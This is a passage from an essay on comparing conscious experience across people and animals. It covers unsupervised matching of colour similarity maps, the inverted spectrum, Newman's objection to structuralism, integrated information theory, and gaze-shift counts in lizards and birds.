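Here *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between colours *i* and *j* on one map, and *D*′ₖₗ is the distance between colours *k* and *l* on the other. *Γ*ᵢₖ is the strength of the link between colour *i* on the first map and colour *k* on the second. The links of every colour have the same total strength. When a match links *i* with *k* and *j* with *l*, it adds to the sum the square of the difference between the two distances, multiplied by the strengths of the two links, so equal distances add nothing.

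Suppose each map has three items. On the first map, A is 2 from B, B is 3 from C, and A is 4 from C. On the second, X is 2 from Y, Y is 3 from Z, and X is 4 from Z. We can pair the items in six ways. If we pair A with X, B with Y and C with Z, all the distances match and the sum is zero.

If we instead pair A with Y and B with X, and leave C with Z, the distance between A and B still matches the distance between X and Y. But B is 3 from C while X is 4 from Z, and A is 4 from C while Y is 3 from Z. If we ignore the strengths and count each distance once, the squared differences add up to 2. The other four pairings give 2, 6, 6 and 8. So only one pairing matches perfectly, and we found it without knowing what any of the items are. If all the items on each map were 3 apart, all six pairings would match perfectly, and we could not tell from the distances which item was which.

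With 93 colours there are far too many possible pairings to try, so the computer made 200 attempts from different starting points and kept the best. Kawakita and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 random pairs of groups and checked how often the computer had matched a colour with itself.

| Groups compared | Same colour was the best match | Same colour among the best three | Same colour among the best five |
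|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Groups with the same type of colour vision matched well, while typical and colour-blind groups matched hardly better than chance. Yet in one comparison between a typical and a colour-blind group, the two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Someone who had used the labels might have concluded that the two maps were much alike. The match probably failed because reds and greens lie close together on the colour-blind map and far apart on the typical one.

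These are maps of groups, so they don't show whether any two individuals match. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that a reliable map of one person would take more than 4,000 judgments from her. They also warn that people may rate colours partly by what they know about them. Two people might therefore agree because they had learned the same colour words.

### The inverted spectrum

In the seventeenth century John Locke described a possibility that philosophers now call the inverted spectrum. Allen explains in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that a tomato might look to one person the way fresh grass looks to another, and vice versa. Both would have learned to call tomatoes red and grass green, so it is hard to see how they could ever discover the difference.

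If all colours were equally different from one another, we could swap any two without changing a single similarity rating. But in the three-item case, where the distances are 2, 3 and 4, every swap changes some of the ratings. Suppose a woman sees red things as others see green things, and green things as others see red ones, but sees orange as everyone else does. She will say that an orange looks more like grass than like a tomato, so her ratings will differ from other people's. An inversion can stay hidden only if the map of colours is symmetrical, so that it matches itself exactly when flipped. Human colour space is asymmetrical, so researchers could in principle detect a simple shuffle of the familiar colours, though they would need maps of individuals.

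They would miss a different kind of inversion. The items at distances 2, 3 and 4 might be three colours for one subject and three sounds for another. The best match would pair each colour with a sound, though the two would be nothing alike. In the same way, all of one person's colour experiences might differ in quality from another's, even with every shade in the same place on the map.

Kawakita and colleagues accept that a structural match is necessary, but not sufficient, for two people to have the same experiences. They had already applied the method to language models in Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. The similarities the models gave for colours matched those of people with typical colour vision, but the researchers do not conclude that the models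 see colours.

Allen quotes a less careful report in *New Scientist*, which called the group's work "the strongest evidence yet" that people share the same experiences of colour. He disputes that having the same overall structure means having the same experiences. He also points out that if each colour depends on its relations to all the others on the map, two people who disagreed only about how turquoise compares with green would see every colour slightly differently, even red. That is hard to believe, which is a reason to doubt that a colour's place on the map is all there is to how it looks.

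### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general difficulty in his 1928 reply to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*. He criticized the view that we know only the structure of the external world. Suppose we know that some relation gives the things in the world a certain structure, but not which relation. Newman pointed out that we can arrange any collection of things in any structure, so long as there are "the right number of them".

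We can give any three things the same structure as the three items on our map. With a spoon, a hat and a piano, for example, we can assign the number 2 to the spoon and the hat, 3 to the hat and the piano, and 4 to the spoon and the piano. So someone who learns that three things stand in *some* relation with this structure has learned only that there are three of them. If we mean no more than this when we say that a bat's experiences have a certain structure, we have said only how many experiences it has.

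Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, thinks this threatens theories of consciousness, especially when researchers apply them to creatures other than humans. We can explain to people which relation we mean by asking them to judge how similar two colours look, but we can't explain it to a bat.

Kleiner argues that the problem disappears if we define structure properly. The usual definition requires only that the items on the map be features of experience. Kleiner would require the same of the relation between them. The numbers we assigned to the spoon, the hat and the piano fail this requirement, because nothing about the objects corresponds to them. The similarity of red to orange meets it, because people experience red as closer to orange than to green. Kleiner takes this approach from Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), who ask in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious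 Experience?* how mathematical structures are connected with actual experience.

Lee can use this to say that the alien's seven dimensions are ways in which its experiences resemble and differ from one another *for the alien*, and not just a pattern that somebody could impose on them. His argument then also needs the concept of similarity between experiences. This is a small addition, since any subject that has had several experiences could presumably form that concept.

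The requirement is harder to meet for someone who studies bats. She may show that a bat's responses to echoes have a certain structure, but a robot's responses could have the same structure. She also needs some reason to think the bat experiences some echoes as more alike than others.

### Does red have a structure of its own?

Similarity ratings show where red lies among the other colours. Researchers disagree about whether red also has a structure of its own. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) believe it does. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* defends integrated information theory, according to which every experience corresponds exactly to a structure of causes and effects within the physical system that has the experience, such as part of a brain. They think an experience feels the way it does because of its own structure, "not relative to something else".

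Visual space is one of their best-developed examples. When we look at a page, each region of it includes smaller regions, lies inside larger ones and overlaps its neighbours. Grasso and colleagues argue that the page would not look extended without this structure. They find the same pattern of inclusion and overlap among the causes and effects in a grid of connected units, wired much like early visual cortex. They treat the flow of time similarly, with a grid whose connections all run in one direction. They have no such account of colour yet, because people can't find any parts in the look of red when they introspect.

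Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, suggest that similarity ratings could help. Someone with portraits of the sisters in a large family could make a table of how much each pair look alike, but nobody could draw a portrait from that table. Hendren and colleagues think that the similarities between colours likewise depend on the inner structure of each colour. They propose calculating the causal structures of the groups of neurons that respond to different colours, then looking for the feature of those structures that reproduces the similarities people report.

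Naotsugu Tsuchiya, one of the researchers in the colour study, has emphasised relations instead. He appeals to the Yoneda lemma, a theorem in category theory, a branch of mathematics. According to the theorem, an object's relations to all the other objects in its category determine what it is, apart from differences that don't affect its structure. On a strong reading of this approach, red is nothing more than its relations to other experiences. Hendren and colleagues reject that view of red but consider the two research programmes complementary.

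Their proposal could help narrow down hypotheses, but many different sets of faces would fit the same table of resemblances. And if researchers choose a feature of the neurons' causal structure because it reproduces the ratings, they can't then cite the ratings as evidence that they chose correctly. They would need a separate test, and Grasso and colleagues describe one. If they are right, changing the causal structure should change the experience, even when the neurons' activity and the person's behaviour stay much the same.

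Hendren and colleagues also think inner structure would answer Newman's objection, since it would explain why the similarities between colours are not arbitrary. That is true only if the causal structure is the structure of the experience. Kleiner complains that the theory gives researchers a mathematical structure for each system but no account of what the parts of that structure correspond to in experience.

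In *Structural qualia*, Loorits (2014) had also argued that red has a hidden structure. Drawing on Francis Crick and Christof Koch, he took the experience of red to be a vast network of unconscious associations, some inherited, with the red things a person and her ancestors have encountered. He thought red seems simple because we misperceive this network. If Loorits is right, a person blind from birth could in principle learn everything there is to know about red, and Nagel's "blank wall" does not exist. Nagel could reply that she would still not know how the network seems to someone who misperceives it, which is what she had wanted to know about red.

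### Lizards, birds and bats

Animals can't rate similarities, so biologists have to rely on their behavior. Irwin (2024), in *What is it like to be a lizard?*, responded to Nagel's challenge by measuring how often lizards and birds shift their gaze. He reasoned that each shift gives the animal a new "frame" of the world, so the rate of shifts indicates how fast its experience changes.

Irwin observed eleven species of lizard, in a museum in Denver and in the Texas desert, and eight species of bird at Denver Zoo. He watched most of them in three to five sessions of ten to twenty minutes, counting every movement of the eyes or head that changed the animal's view. If one unusually restless species is left out of each group, the lizards averaged 8.4 gaze shifts a minute and the birds 41.9. A typical gaze therefore lasted about seven seconds for a lizard and 1.4 seconds for a bird.

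Species vary widely around the averages. Collared lizards held each gaze for 26 seconds on average, and one chuckwalla, a large desert lizard, held a single gaze for 107 seconds. The little striped whiptail, which hunts insects almost constantly and has to watch for predators, changed its view every 1.7 seconds, about as often as a sea eagle. The paradise tanager, a small songbird, changed its view twice a second. Irwin also recorded how often the water monitor, a large hunting lizard, flicked its tongue to sample chemicals. It flicked its tongue more often when it shifted its gaze more often, so its experience may change in taste or smell at the same time as in sight.

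A blind person or a Martian could understand the description "five times as fast", so it has the form Nagel wanted, but it is less clear that it describes experience. A man at the cinema may keep his eyes on the screen for two hours while what he sees changes every second. A motionless chuckwalla could be watching an ant or feeling the rock grow warmer. Irwin assumes that the animals are conscious and that each glance marks one unit of their experience, but his counts would be the same if neither were true. He also observed few animals, mostly large ones from zoos and museums, and often watched the same individual several times.

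Researchers could run a study with bats that is closer to the colour study. They could reward a bat for responding to one echo and then record how often it responded to others, assuming that it would respond most to those that seemed most like the first. With enough trials and echoes, they could map how similar the echoes seemed to the bat, and use the unlabelled method to compare this map with one based on the ratings of people who had learned to echolocate by clicking. If the maps matched, a zoologist who had taken the ten-week course would have a better reason to start from her own clicks when she tried to imagine sonar, and would know which ones to start from. If the bat's map had a dimension that the human map lacked, she would have some idea of what she could not build from her own experience.
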